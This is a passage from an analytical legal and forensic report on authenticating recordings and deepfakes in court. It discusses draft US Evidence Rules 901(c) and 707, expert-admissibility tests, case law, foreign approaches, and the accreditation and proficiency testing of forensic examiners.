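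The judge dismissed the whole case in September 2025 rather than just excluding the fakes. She considered this proportionate to the plaintiffs' abuse of the court's trust and wanted to deter others. The penalty makes sense for people who knowingly submit a fake, but it would be far too harsh for someone who received one and believed it was genuine. This is why it mattered that she had rejected the plaintiff's explanation.

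Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. This admission may matter more than the dismissal. She caught two fakes by eye, but they were very poor. To detect better ones, she would have needed an examiner, and neither side had hired one.

### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has worked since 2023 on an addition to Rule 901 for such disputes. Its draft, Rule 901(c), has two steps:

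1. The opponent must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone fabricated the item, in whole or in part, with generative AI. Merely calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. If the opponent does that, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

The opponent would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court excuses this requirement. The rule would apply to items certified under Rule 902 as well.

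| Question | Who has to show it | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can the jury see the recording under Rule 901? | Proponent | A reasonable juror could find it genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c), first step | Opponent | A reasonable person could find that AI fabricated it |
| Draft Rule 901(c), second step | Proponent | The judge finds it more likely genuine than not |

Suppose the defence says that AI replaced the man's face in Ben's warehouse clip. Today, Ben's testimony is enough to authenticate the clip even if the defence has an earlier version with a different face. Under the draft, the earlier version should satisfy the first step. The committee's explanatory note says that a witness's knowledge would not ordinarily satisfy the second step, because the witness may sincerely believe a fake is real. If the judge put the chance that the clip was genuine at 40%, the jury would not see it.

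A detector's flag alone should rarely satisfy the first step. In the previous section's example, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 20 raised the probability that a face had been replaced to only 29%. But an opponent may struggle to get stronger evidence without access to the original file or device. In *United States v. Martinez*, a 2026 case in California, a defendant who said that wiretap recordings were fake asked to inspect the recording equipment. The court refused and told him he could make his argument to the jury. Under the draft, a court that refused such a request might deny the defendant the evidence he needs for the first step.

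The draft's restriction to generative AI creates another problem. An examiner may be able to tell that someone inserted a face, but not whether they used AI or ordinary editing software. On a strict reading, the opponent would have good evidence of forgery but would still fail the first step. The committee chose the narrow wording partly so that lawyers could not attack a security video merely because someone had sharpened it with AI. A rule that covered fabrication with any tool but excluded ordinary enhancement could achieve the same thing.

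The draft rule also depends on an opposing party being present to challenge the recording. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice, make a threatening message and get a restraining order against him. Judges often grant an initial order after hearing only one side. The draft also would not have prevented the Texas indictment that rested on an informant's false recording, because the rules of evidence do not apply to grand juries.

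### The argument over a higher standard

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, argued for the new rule in an April 2026 memo. Under the current test, serious evidence of fakery may not affect whether a recording is admitted, because the proponent needs only enough evidence to persuade a reasonable juror that it is genuine. Anyone can now make a convincing fake, and Capra thinks judges will recognize fakes better than jurors because judges will see more of them. Judges already screen expert testimony under the higher standard for a similar reason.

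Edward Cheng, another law professor, thinks no new rule is necessary. Jurors have trusted recordings because forgeries were hard to make and therefore rare. He argues that if forgeries become common, jurors will trust recordings less and focus instead on the witness who presents them. Some jurors will make mistakes in the meantime, but jurors also trust eyewitnesses too much, and courts generally handle that with cross-examination, expert witnesses and occasional warnings to the jury.

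Capra persuasively replies that many juries could be fooled before attitudes adjust. Even afterwards, general distrust would not help anyone tell a genuine video from a fake, because it would count equally against both. Cheng's comparison with eyewitnesses also weakens his argument, since jurors have had centuries to learn how unreliable eyewitnesses can be and still trust them too much.

Capra is somewhat too confident in judges. Legal training gave people no advantage in the study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, and judges seldom learn whether they were right about a disputed recording, so experience with such recordings may not help them much. A better reason to involve judges is that they can hear experts before trial and order a party to produce the original file.

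The two also differ over the liar's dividend. Capra reads Cheng as willing to let lawyers routinely tell juries that any recording might be fake. According to the committee's note, judges can already stop this. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected it to the defendant's case. In 2021 a judge in New York overturned a verdict after a lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". In *Amyda*, by contrast, the defence argued to the jury, without offering any evidence, that the video was fake.

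Rejecting an unsupported claim can still take a lot of work. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino said a 2.44-second jolt in its surveillance footage proved that someone had inserted fake speech. The police and the casino's owner responded with sworn statements and an expert's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. A clear first step might have ended the dispute sooner.

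### What federal judges reported

In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center sent a survey to federal trial and bankruptcy judges, and 45% of them answered. Fifteen of 931 judges reported a deepfake challenge, and ten of those 15 had seen only one in the previous two years. Most of the challenges came in civil cases.

| | Judges who had seen a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Required, or would require, an initial showing from the challenger | 8 of 17 (47%) | 745 of 905 (82%) |
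| Want the rules amended | 5 of 15 (33%) | 487 of 889 (55%) |

(The 17 include two judges who skipped the question about whether they had seen a challenge.)

Fifteen judges are too few to show that judges lose interest in a new rule once they have dealt with a real case, as the second row might suggest. The true share among such judges could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The gap in the first row is less likely to be due to chance, although some challengers may have supplied evidence before the judge had to ask for it.

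Of the 679 judges who described what they would require, 42% wanted minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, 35% would accept a good reason for suspicion, and only 3% would insist on an expert. Many judges would therefore ask for less than the draft's first step, which requires evidence and not just an argument.

The survey counts challenges, so it misses any fake that nobody challenged and includes baseless accusations. The researchers could trace only four of the cases. One was the Texas informant's. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip of a video the court had already admitted, which is not what the committee was worried about. The survey also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes and heard *M.S.*, *Amyda* and *Mendones*.

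### Where the rulemaking stands

In May 2026, the committee decided not to propose Rule 901(c) for now. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that few courts had yet faced deepfakes. The committee is keeping the draft ready in case that changes. It planned to ask technologists and lawyers at its fall meeting whether the rule is necessary and whether it should cover all AI. It also postponed proposed Rule 707, which concerns the reliability of AI output that a party offers without an expert.

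Changing a federal rule already takes years, and waiting to publish a draft adds to the delay. Capra calculated that a draft released for comment after the May meeting could have taken effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, one approved in spring 2027 could not take effect until December 2029. Capra had suggested publishing the draft and withdrawing it if the problem did not materialize. That seems the better plan, since the committee could have collected comments during a year it will otherwise spend waiting.

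States can move faster. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This duty applies even when nobody objects, so it covers some of the hearings that Rule 901(c) would miss. But it gives little protection when a litigant has no lawyer, or when a client's fake is good enough to deceive the lawyer.

### Canada and England

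Canada's federal test is almost the same as Rule 901. Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, the party offering an electronic document needs evidence "capable of supporting a finding" that it is what it is claimed to be. The act also lets courts presume that a document is intact if the computer system holding it was working properly. This helps to detect accidental corruption, but a properly working computer stores a fake as accurately as a genuine file.

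For video, Canadian courts have focused on accuracy. In *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), the Alberta Court of Appeal held that prosecutors need not prove that a recording is unaltered, as long as other evidence shows that it is a substantially accurate and fair depiction. This rule is sensible for a video converted to another format, but it is harder to apply when the alleged alteration is one face in an otherwise accurate scene.

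Civil courts in England and Wales treat a party as admitting that a document disclosed by the other side, which can include a video or sound recording, is authentic unless that party serves a notice requiring proof at trial. The deadline is the last date for serving witness statements or seven days after disclosure, whichever is later. The notice does not have to include evidence of forgery, so a party can make the other side prove a recording more easily than under draft Rule 901(c).

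### Proving that a recording is fake

Sometimes a party has to prove that a recording is synthetic, for example when prosecutors charge someone with making it. Showing that nobody has authenticated the recording is not enough because, as Wilson wrote in *M.S.*, a failure to authenticate evidence "does not mean the evidence was false". In a criminal trial, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the recording is fake and that the defendant was responsible for it.

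The false recording of the principal in Pikesville could have tested this. Police linked the school's former athletic director to an email account that had sent the recording. In 2025 he entered an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting the school, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide whether the evidence proved the voice was a clone.

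Defendants can raise the same question. In *United States v. Schram* (2025), a man facing charges over child sexual abuse images suggested that the children in them might be computer-generated. The Eighth Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to disprove this possibility when he had offered no concrete facts to support it. That was reasonable for images from a period when less than 1% of such material in circulation was highly realistic synthetic imagery, according to a 2023 report the court cited. As that share rises, the suggestion will become more plausible even without evidence about the particular image, and prosecutors will have more reason to obtain the original files or identify the children.

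## When courts accept a forensic method or expert

A court that admits a recording may still refuse to hear an expert who has analysed it. Expert evidence has to pass a separate and usually harder test, because jurors can watch a video for themselves but can't easily judge whether a method of analysing it works.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The older of the two American tests comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The court held that a method must be generally accepted in its field. Washington State, New York and Illinois still use this test.

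In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test for federal courts, and most states have followed. Under *Daubert*, a judge considers several factors, none decisive on its own: whether the method is testable and has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

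Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Since December 2023, it has expressly required the proponent to show that the testimony more likely than not:

- will help the jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable methods
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

According to Furman, many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury. The judge must find it "more likely than not" that the method is reliable, but being right 51% of the time doesn't by itself make a method reliable enough.

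Under *Frye*, a method's error rate matters only if it affects what specialists think, so a field can accept a method that nobody has properly tested. Under *Daubert*, judges look at the error rate directly, but there is no maximum. In *US v. James* (2024), prosecutors cited studies in which firearms examiners' error rates were mostly 0% and at most 1.6%. The court allowed the examiners in the case to give their opinions but not to claim 100% certainty.

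A low error rate can also depend on how a study counts "inconclusive" answers. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs that do not match. They wrongly call one a match, correctly reject 49 and call 50 inconclusive. The error rate is 1% if the inconclusive answers are included and 2% if they are left out.

### Voiceprints

A voiceprint is a printed spectrogram of someone's speech. An examiner compared a spectrogram of the unknown speaker with one of a suspect saying the same words, and usually listened to both recordings. Lawrence Kersta of Bell Labs promoted the method in 1962, reporting that trainees matched voices correctly about 99% of the time. Other researchers reported higher error rates. In a 1968 study, people who compared spectrograms were wrong about 21% of the time, while people who only listened were wrong about 6% of the time.

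The largest early study, which Oscar Tosi published in 1972, involved about 35,000 comparisons. In the conditions most like casework, examiners identified the wrong speaker about 6% of the time and missed the right one about 13% of the time. Tosi calculated that these figures would fall to about 2% and 5% if examiners gave no answer when they were unsure. But his speakers were cooperative students, while callers in real cases may be frightened, disguising their voices or speaking on a bad line.

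The FBI asked the National Research Council to review voiceprint identification. Richard Bolt of the Watergate tape panel chaired the council's committee, which reported in 1979 that error rates varied widely with the conditions. The available estimates covered only a few of the conditions found in real cases, and the committee did not consider them an adequate basis for courts to judge the method's reliability. It took no position on whether courts should admit voiceprints.

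The FBI used them to guide investigations but not as evidence in court. In 1986 it reported on 2,000 of its own comparisons. Its examiners had reached a confident conclusion in only 696, and it knew of three mistakes. The true number may have been higher, because the FBI was relying on what investigators later learned about each case. A mistaken identification that nobody discovered would have counted as a success.

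Courts disagreed about voiceprints partly because *Frye* does not specify whose acceptance counts. Massachusetts admitted them in 1975, giving most weight to the views of people with direct experience of the method. California excluded them the next year in *People v. Kelly*. The only expert witness was a police officer who had built his career on voiceprints, and the court held that he could not speak for scientists in general. Courts still disagreed after *Daubert*. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the use of voiceprints in 1999, and a federal judge in Texas excluded them in 2003.

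The courts that excluded voiceprints had the better argument. Practitioners know how to use a method, but they rarely find out whether their conclusions in a case were correct, so their confidence is poor evidence that the method works.

### United States v. Railey

In *United States v. Railey*, a criminal case in federal court in Alabama, the defence in 2011 challenged sensor fingerprint evidence, which links a picture to a camera by the noise from the camera's sensor. By then, the method had much stronger support than voiceprints ever did. The large 2009 test had produced very few false matches, and other researchers could repeat the procedure because the formulas were public.

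Researchers have since described the method as court-approved, but they usually cite *Railey* by its docket number, not by a published opinion. The case is a weak precedent because later courts cannot easily find out which evidence persuaded the judge or how strongly the expert was allowed to state the match.

The court in *Railey* reasonably admitted the method on the evidence of the time, but the 2009 error rate applied only to pictures like those in the test. Those pictures came from Flickr, where people tend to post their better photographs, so the rate may not hold for very dark or overexposed ones. The test also predates the phone processing that later caused false matches. Regardless of the ruling in *Railey*, a judge deciding today whether the method was reliably applied to a picture from a new phone should ask for tests on other phones of that model.

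### The screams in the Zimmerman case

In February 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer in Florida, shot and killed 17-year-old Trayvon Martin and claimed self-defence. A neighbour's emergency call recorded someone screaming before the shot. If the screams were Martin's, they would undermine Zimmerman's account.

Two prosecution experts gave opinions on who was screaming. Tom Owen used voice recognition software to compare the screams with Zimmerman's ordinary speech. He considered the resulting 48% match too low for the voice to be Zimmerman's. Alan Reich listened closely, analysed the sound and concluded that the screams were probably Martin's. He also reported hearing words that other experts could not hear.

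At a hearing in June 2013, the defence called specialists who disputed both methods. Hirotaka Nakasone of the FBI testified that only about three seconds of the screaming were free of other voices, which was too little to compare. Owen had made the sample long enough for his software by repeating a short stretch of screaming, which added no information about the voice.

Judge Debra Nelson excluded both experts. She applied *Frye*, because Florida was not due to switch to *Daubert* until 1 July, and found no adequate evidence that their techniques were generally accepted or had been tested and found reliable. She was clearly right. A person's scream differs greatly from their normal speech, so Owen's software might well have given a low score even if Zimmerman was screaming. Without tests on the screams of known people, nobody could say how often that happens, and the score's likelihood ratio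 could have been close to 1.

Despite the ruling, the jury still heard lay witnesses identify the voice. Relatives and friends of both men testified about whose voice it was, and each side said it was their own man's. Nobody had tested their ability to recognize a scream either, but *Frye* applies only to experts. The jury acquitted Zimmerman.

### State v. Puloka

Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a shooting in Washington State in 2021. A bystander's ten-second phone video of the shooting was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The defence wanted to show the jury a second version that its expert had enhanced with Topaz Labs software because the original was blurred and low-resolution.

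Ordinary clarification uses only what the camera recorded. If an examiner doubles the brightness of two neighbouring pixels with values of 20 and 25, they become 40 and 50, which makes an existing difference easier to see. Averaging 16 frames of a motionless scene reduces random noise to about a quarter of its original level. Ordinary enlargement adds pixels, but it follows a simple rule, so it might insert a pixel of 120 between pixels of 100 and 140.

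AI enhancement software, by contrast, might insert a 60 between those pixels because a dark line often separated similar areas in its training pictures. In a video of a shooting, that line could look like the barrel of a gun. Nobody can tell from the recording whether the line belongs there, because many detailed scenes produce the same blurred picture. For example, suppose the software replaces one recorded pixel with a value of 100 with 16 smaller ones. Sixteen pixels of 100 have the right average, but so do eight of 50 and eight of 150. The software chooses the arrangement that is most likely based on its training.

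The problem with the enhanced version was that nobody could tell which details came from the camera. The prosecution's expert found that it had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, but that figure alone proves little, since ordinary enlargement by four in each direction gives the same increase.

Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Washington uses the *Frye* standard, and Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that he looked for acceptance among forensic video analysts, not among the filmmakers who widely use the software. This was sensible, because a court needs an accurate picture, and filmmakers' use of the software doesn't show that it produces one. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes his concern that the evidence could lead to a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about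 how the software worked.

Excluding a defendant's evidence in a murder trial is a serious step, but the jury could still watch the original video. The defence might have had a better case if its expert had used a similar phone, in similar light, to film people holding known objects, and then counted how often the software added or removed something important. Criminal Legal News notes that most consumer enhancement tools have never been validated for forensic use. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision but expect courts to eventually accept similar technology.

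### The demand for tests on known cases

In a broad 2009 review of forensic science, the National Research Council concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) turned this criticism into a test in 2016. It asked two questions about any method that compares features:

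1. **Is it valid in principle?** Researchers must have tested it on samples with known answers and found that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate. If the method depends on human judgment, this requires studies in which many examiners make comparisons without knowing the answers.
2. **Is it valid as applied?** The examiner must be able to use the method well, must have done so in this case, and must report error rates from relevant tests.

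PCAST held that experience and professional judgment cannot replace such tests. It also wanted courts to hear both the measured error rate and how high the true rate might plausibly be. In one fingerprint study, examiners made six false identifications in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604. With so few errors, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306.

The Attorney General said the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility, and the National District Attorneys Association accused the council of usurping the role of the courts. Forensic practitioners complained that the council included none of them and had dismissed useful studies. In 2021 the department argued that no single kind of study should be required, and that an average error rate from volunteers is not the error rate of a particular examiner or laboratory.

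The last objection is partly right, since a careful examiner may do better than the average and a careless one worse. But this is a reason to test the individual examiner too, and a jury has even less information without any error rate. The objection to requiring one kind of study is also partly right for a method such as shadow analysis, because another expert can check the geometry. Even there, someone has to test how often examiners mark the wrong points.

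PCAST did not assess methods for authenticating recordings, but examiners in this field can meet its demands more easily than most other forensic examiners because they can make their own test material.

### Would a detector's score pass?

Suppose an expert wants to tell a jury that a commercial detector rated Ben's warehouse clip as probably genuine. Under *Frye*, the party offering the testimony would have to show that forensic examiners generally accept the detector for this purpose. Its popularity with journalists or social media companies would not be enough if the court followed *Puloka*. Acceptance could be hard to show when even OpenAI, a leading developer of generative models, has doubts about detection. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that the company warned American courts about this in October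 2026.

Under *Daubert*, the detector does better on the first factor, testability, because anyone with access can test it. The error-rate factor is harder to satisfy, for three reasons.

Detectors change from version to version, so the expert has to show that the error rates come from the version used to examine the clip. Repeatability is easier to check, because a judge could upload the disputed clip to the detector twice and compare the results. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge assessing an expert's use of Microsoft's Copilot asked it the same question several times and got a different figure each time.

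**The training data is secret.** A test that includes pictures used to train the detector will overstate its accuracy. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test pictures were in the training data, and the detector gets 99% of those right but only 75% of the others. Its measured accuracy is 84.6%, although it would be right only 75% of the time on new pictures. An opposing party who can't inspect the training data can avoid this problem by using test recordings made after that version of the detector was released.

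**Nobody knows the error rate for the particular file in dispute.** Hive's detector had no false alarms on Ali's 200 genuine Flickr pictures, so PCAST's approach would put its false positive rate at no more than about 1.5%. That figure is weak evidence of how the detector performs on a compressed video from a current phone, and the same detector wrongly flagged the café video of Netanyahu. An expert who has only the Flickr figure may satisfy Rule 702's requirement that the method be reliable, but not its requirement that the method be reliably applied to the case.

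Legal scholars disagree about whether a court should also require an explanation of how such software reaches its answers. Daniel Capra's April 2026 memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes both sides. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito would exclude a system if nobody can trace how it reached its conclusion. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney think good independent tests could be enough. They borrow a comparison between an aircraft that has completed 100 safe flights and one that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe.

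Most people would board the second aircraft. But an aircraft could complete 100 flights safely even if its crash rate were nearly 3% per flight, so relying on testing requires many tests. An explanation also helps in deciding which tests are relevant. Jurs and DeVito describe software that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the background. Testing it on more pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them would not have exposed the mistake. Testing should count for more than explanation, provided that the test material varies as real cases do.

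None of the recent rulings Capra discusses concerns whether a deepfake detector's score is admissible. His selection isn't exhaustive, so a court may have ruled on one in 2025 or 2026. The closest guidance comes from cases about other software. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a federal court in Delaware excluded calculations partly because the expert could not explain how a commercial tool had produced its scores. An expert who can report a deepfake detector's score of 86% but can't explain how the detector produced it is in a similar position.

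### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on software. It is less clear whether it applies when a police officer uploads a clip to a detector and hands the court the printout. The officer isn't testifying as an expert, so the party offering the printout may need only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the detector works.

Courts can require very little evidence that a device works. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had hidden an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope to find out who was taking her post. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once by posting something to her brother. A federal appeals court accepted this as a sufficient foundation. The result was probably right, since AirTags are in wide use and anyone can check where one is. A single test would be almost worthless as evidence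 that a detector of AI-generated media works.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the version published in August 2025, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person. That version exempted "simple scientific instruments". Rule 707 would cover output acknowledged to come from a machine, such as a detector's score, while draft Rule 901(c) deals with recordings that someone is accused of faking.

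By Capra's count, three comments supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American Civil Liberties Union said that prosecutors already present the output of investigative tools through police officers who don't know how the tools work. It wanted courts to require an expert every time. The Justice Department called the rule premature, arguing that real examples were few and existing rules were adequate. It also warned that parties might fight tactically over a tool because one ruling could affect many later cases. Another danger is that a court will apply a ruling on one version of a detector to its successor.

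Many critics thought the wording was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a literal reading would make a computer printout machine-generated evidence. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, noted that a mercury thermometer, one of the rule's examples of a simple instrument, does not generate its reading by machine. Capra replied that the rule covers only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, so a dashcam video would not qualify. He is right about the text, but a rule that so many lawyers misread probably needs better wording. The New York City Bar Association suggested distinguishing machines that measure from machines that infer, which would put a camera's clock in the first group and a detector in the second.

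In May 2026 the advisory committee revised the draft. It now refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. Furman lists further questions for judges, including whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system and whether others can reproduce its output.

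The new wording has problems too. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that reports a camera match whenever a score passes 60 might fit that definition, even though it only applies a fixed formula. The rule may also have little effect on disputes under draft Rule 901(c). Judges are generally not bound by the evidence rules when deciding admissibility, so an opponent might use a detector's flag to ask for an inquiry even if the jury could never see the flag.

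The advisory committee did not ask for a second round of public comment. In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees it, left both the proposed rule and the draft on deepfakes for further study, according to Proskauer. LexVisio (2026) reports that the advisory committee scheduled a discussion with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Unless a rule passes, a party opposing a detector's printout that is offered without an expert will have to persuade the judge that the printout is expert testimony and that Rule 702 already applies.

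## Standards, testing and independence for examiners and toolmakers

Judges can seldom test an expert's method themselves, so they look for signs that someone else has. The expert may cite a published guide, a laboratory's accreditation, a proficiency test or a product's accuracy figures. Each guards against a different kind of error, and some provide very little evidence that an examiner would recognize a synthetic video.

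### Written standards

A written standard makes it harder for examiners to choose their steps to suit the client and gives the other side something to check the work against. SWGDE has about 90 members from law enforcement, private practice, law and universities, who agree on its guides by consensus. The guides bind an examiner only if a laboratory or regulator adopts them.

SWGDE's image guide, revised in 2025, gives little advice on AI generators. It tells examiners to look at the people in the picture, including their hair, pores, number of fingers, and the places where skin touches skin. These checks don't help with a picture that has no people in it, such as one of an empty flooded street, and good generators now seldom get fingers wrong. The guide is more useful on the limits of its methods. It acknowledges that a person may be unable to tell that a single frame was generated, recommends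 examining a series of pictures, and requires a second trained person to review the results independently.

SWGDE's 2024 *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* does not discuss generated video. It requires validated tools and warns against relying on any single analysis, which is sound advice for any recording. But one of its suggested conclusions, "consistent with an original", is uninformative. In summer 2026, SWGDE's current audio authentication guide dated from 2018, and no title on its list of current documents mentioned synthetic media. ENFSI's image authentication manual dates from 2021, the year before text-to-image generators came into general use.

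In the United States, NIST created OSAC to review forensic standards and list those it endorses on a registry. According to Forensic Focus, none of OSAC's original 23 subcommittees covered digital evidence. The registry had grown to 262 standards by September 2026. OSAC's *Video/Imaging Technology & Analysis Subcommittee* lists 11 of them on its page, including standards for photographing scars and copying data from video recorders. None has authentication or synthetic media in its title, and the 2021 draft guide to image authentication is not among them.

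OSAC has started to address generative AI elsewhere. In a January reference document, OSAC (2026) warns about using it to improve pictures for facial recognition and reminds examiners to base their final opinion on the original image. The agenda for OSAC's *Forensic Science Standards Board Meeting* (2026) in July still listed "Discussion on AI in OSAC" as a future topic.

More than 290 forensic providers take part in the registry's implementation programme, according to OSAC (2026). This is evidence that providers are adopting the guides, but it doesn't show whether the guides reduce mistakes. Testing that would require giving the same recordings to examiners who follow a guide and examiners who don't. Until someone does this, the best reason to trust the guides is that their general advice, such as comparing a file with reference files from the same device, makes sense whatever produced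 the file, though their lists of visible flaws deserve much less trust.

### Accreditation

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories of every kind. An accreditation body sends assessors to check that a laboratory validates and documents its methods, trains its staff, maintains its equipment and investigates its mistakes. These checks guard mainly against carelessness and improvised methods. They offer less protection against an employee who falsifies results, because assessors see only a sample of the work and usually announce their visits.

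A laboratory is accredited only for the activities listed on its schedule. If a laboratory reports that nobody replaced the man's face in Ben's warehouse clip, the opposing lawyer should ask for the schedule, because accreditation for copying data from phones is no evidence that the laboratory can detect a replaced face.

The minutes of the Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026) record a continuing debate about how well the quality system works in England and Wales. Members said that some standards fit digital forensics poorly and that assessors apply them differently. ISO 21043, a newer family of standards, may help with the first problem because it was written for forensic science and has separate parts on interpretation and reporting.

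### The statutory code in England and Wales

Since October 2023, forensic providers in England and Wales have had to follow a statutory code that the Forensic Science Regulator issues under a 2021 act. The Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* explains that examiners must declare in their reports whether they complied. A court can take non-compliance into account, but the evidence is not automatically excluded.

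The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) estimates the share of casework that complied in each field. The years run from July to July, so the first column covers the period before the code took effect.

| Activity | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and analysing data from devices | 19% | 37% | 33% |
| Recovering and processing CCTV footage | 22% | 21% | 59% |
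| Specialist video work | 2% | 18% | 19% |
| Technical audio work | 9% | 7% | 2% |

For human DNA analysis, the figure in 2024–25 was 99.99%.

It is hard to tell how much digital forensics has improved. Only 80 of the 136 organizations on the survey platform responded in 2025, and the Regulator changed its counting method between surveys. It judged a whole field by one activity in 2023, and says it counted every activity in 2025. Yet it also says that, for device data, the 2025 questions led organizations to report the whole field as non-compliant if one activity was. The Regulator attributes the fall in audio compliance to police forces following a national framework instead of seeking accreditation. That may be right, but forces can use the same framework for CCTV, where compliance rose sharply.

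The row for specialist video obscures the worst result because it combines recovering footage with analysing it. Accreditation is the only way to comply, and no organization holds it for analysis, the part closest to authentication, so the 19% must come from recovery and processing. The gap is old. The Justice Gap's *‘Inexcusable’ failures in capacity in forensics market, reports watchdog* reports that an earlier Regulator, Gillian Tully, found in her final report that no provider of image comparison had the correct accreditation.

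A non-compliant unit may still do good work and lack only the paperwork. But only 27% of units doing specialist video work said they had validated their methods, while 76% considered their equipment fit for purpose. Without validation, many of them probably could not know whether it was.

The Regulator can investigate a provider and order it to stop or change its work. In 2024–25 it received 183 reports of possible quality failures, 54 of them in digital forensics, and 149 were still open when the year ended. It used its formal power to demand information five times and issued no compliance notices. The organizations concerned made 77% of the reports themselves, which suggests that many providers are willing to admit mistakes, but also means that the system depends heavily on providers noticing their own mistakes.

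### Complaints about the cost

Under the code's first version, assessors inspected all 149 sites where police forces base their crime scene investigators, even when sites in one force followed the same procedures. Under Version 2, which took effect in October 2025, they assess each force's department once. The Regulator expects this and related changes to save the police about £1 million a year.

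Members of the Forensic Science Regulator's specialist group said that digital units spend a great deal of effort on validation, some of it out of proportion to the risk, and that clearer guidance would let them adopt one another's results. Sharing results makes sense where laboratories use the same tool on the same kind of file, though each should still confirm that the tool works on its own equipment. A blanket reduction in testing would be harder to defend, since another member warned that companies are offering the police large amounts of new technology without enough testing.

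### Why announced tests overstate performance

In a proficiency test, an examiner analyses material for which the organizer already knows the correct answer. Such tests can expose serious problems. In October 2023 the Forensic Science Regulator learned of unsatisfactory results in proficiency tests on estimating vehicle speed from video. Its inquiry grew to involve 48 organizations, none of which was accredited for that work. The Regulator said that the basic science was mostly sound, but that few units had tested the whole procedure, including how they chose pixels and determined the frame rate.

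A wrong frame rate alone can ruin such an estimate. Suppose a car travels 10 metres in 20 frames. At 25 frames per second, that takes 0.8 seconds, so the speed is 45 km/h. If the recorder saved only 20 frames per second, the car took 1 second and its speed was 36 km/h.

Examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, so they may spend more time on it, ask a colleague to check the answer, or avoid a doubtful conclusion they would have risked in a routine case. Suppose an examiner makes a mistake in 10% of ordinary cases but only 2% of tests. The examiner's chance of passing five yearly tests in a row is about 90%, but it would be 59% with only ordinary care.

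The tests may also be too easy. PCAST's 2016 report quoted the head of a leading test supplier as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community". A supplier has little reason to set tests that many customers will fail if those customers can go elsewhere.

### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which took over the city's forensic work from the police in 2014, mixes test cases into its examiners' ordinary workload. Its quality staff prepare the evidence and submit it as if it came from an investigator. Hundl and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2020 that the center submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018 and completed 901. Analysts recognized only 51 as tests.

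That low number shows that the samples were realistic, not that the answers were right. A later study by Neuman and colleagues provides better evidence on accuracy for firearms. Across 51 blind cases, examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations. However, they called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive even though the correct answer was an identification or an elimination, which a laboratory that counted only wrong answers would have missed.

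The programme includes the center's digital and its audio and video sections, but the overall total also covers blood, drugs and fingerprints, so it doesn't give an error rate for video authentication. Blind tests also take more work to prepare in this field, because an examiner who receives a disputed clip may ask for the phone, the witness's account and other clips from the same day, and all of these have to be consistent. Case managers who act as intermediaries between investigators and examiners make it easier to hide that a case is a test.

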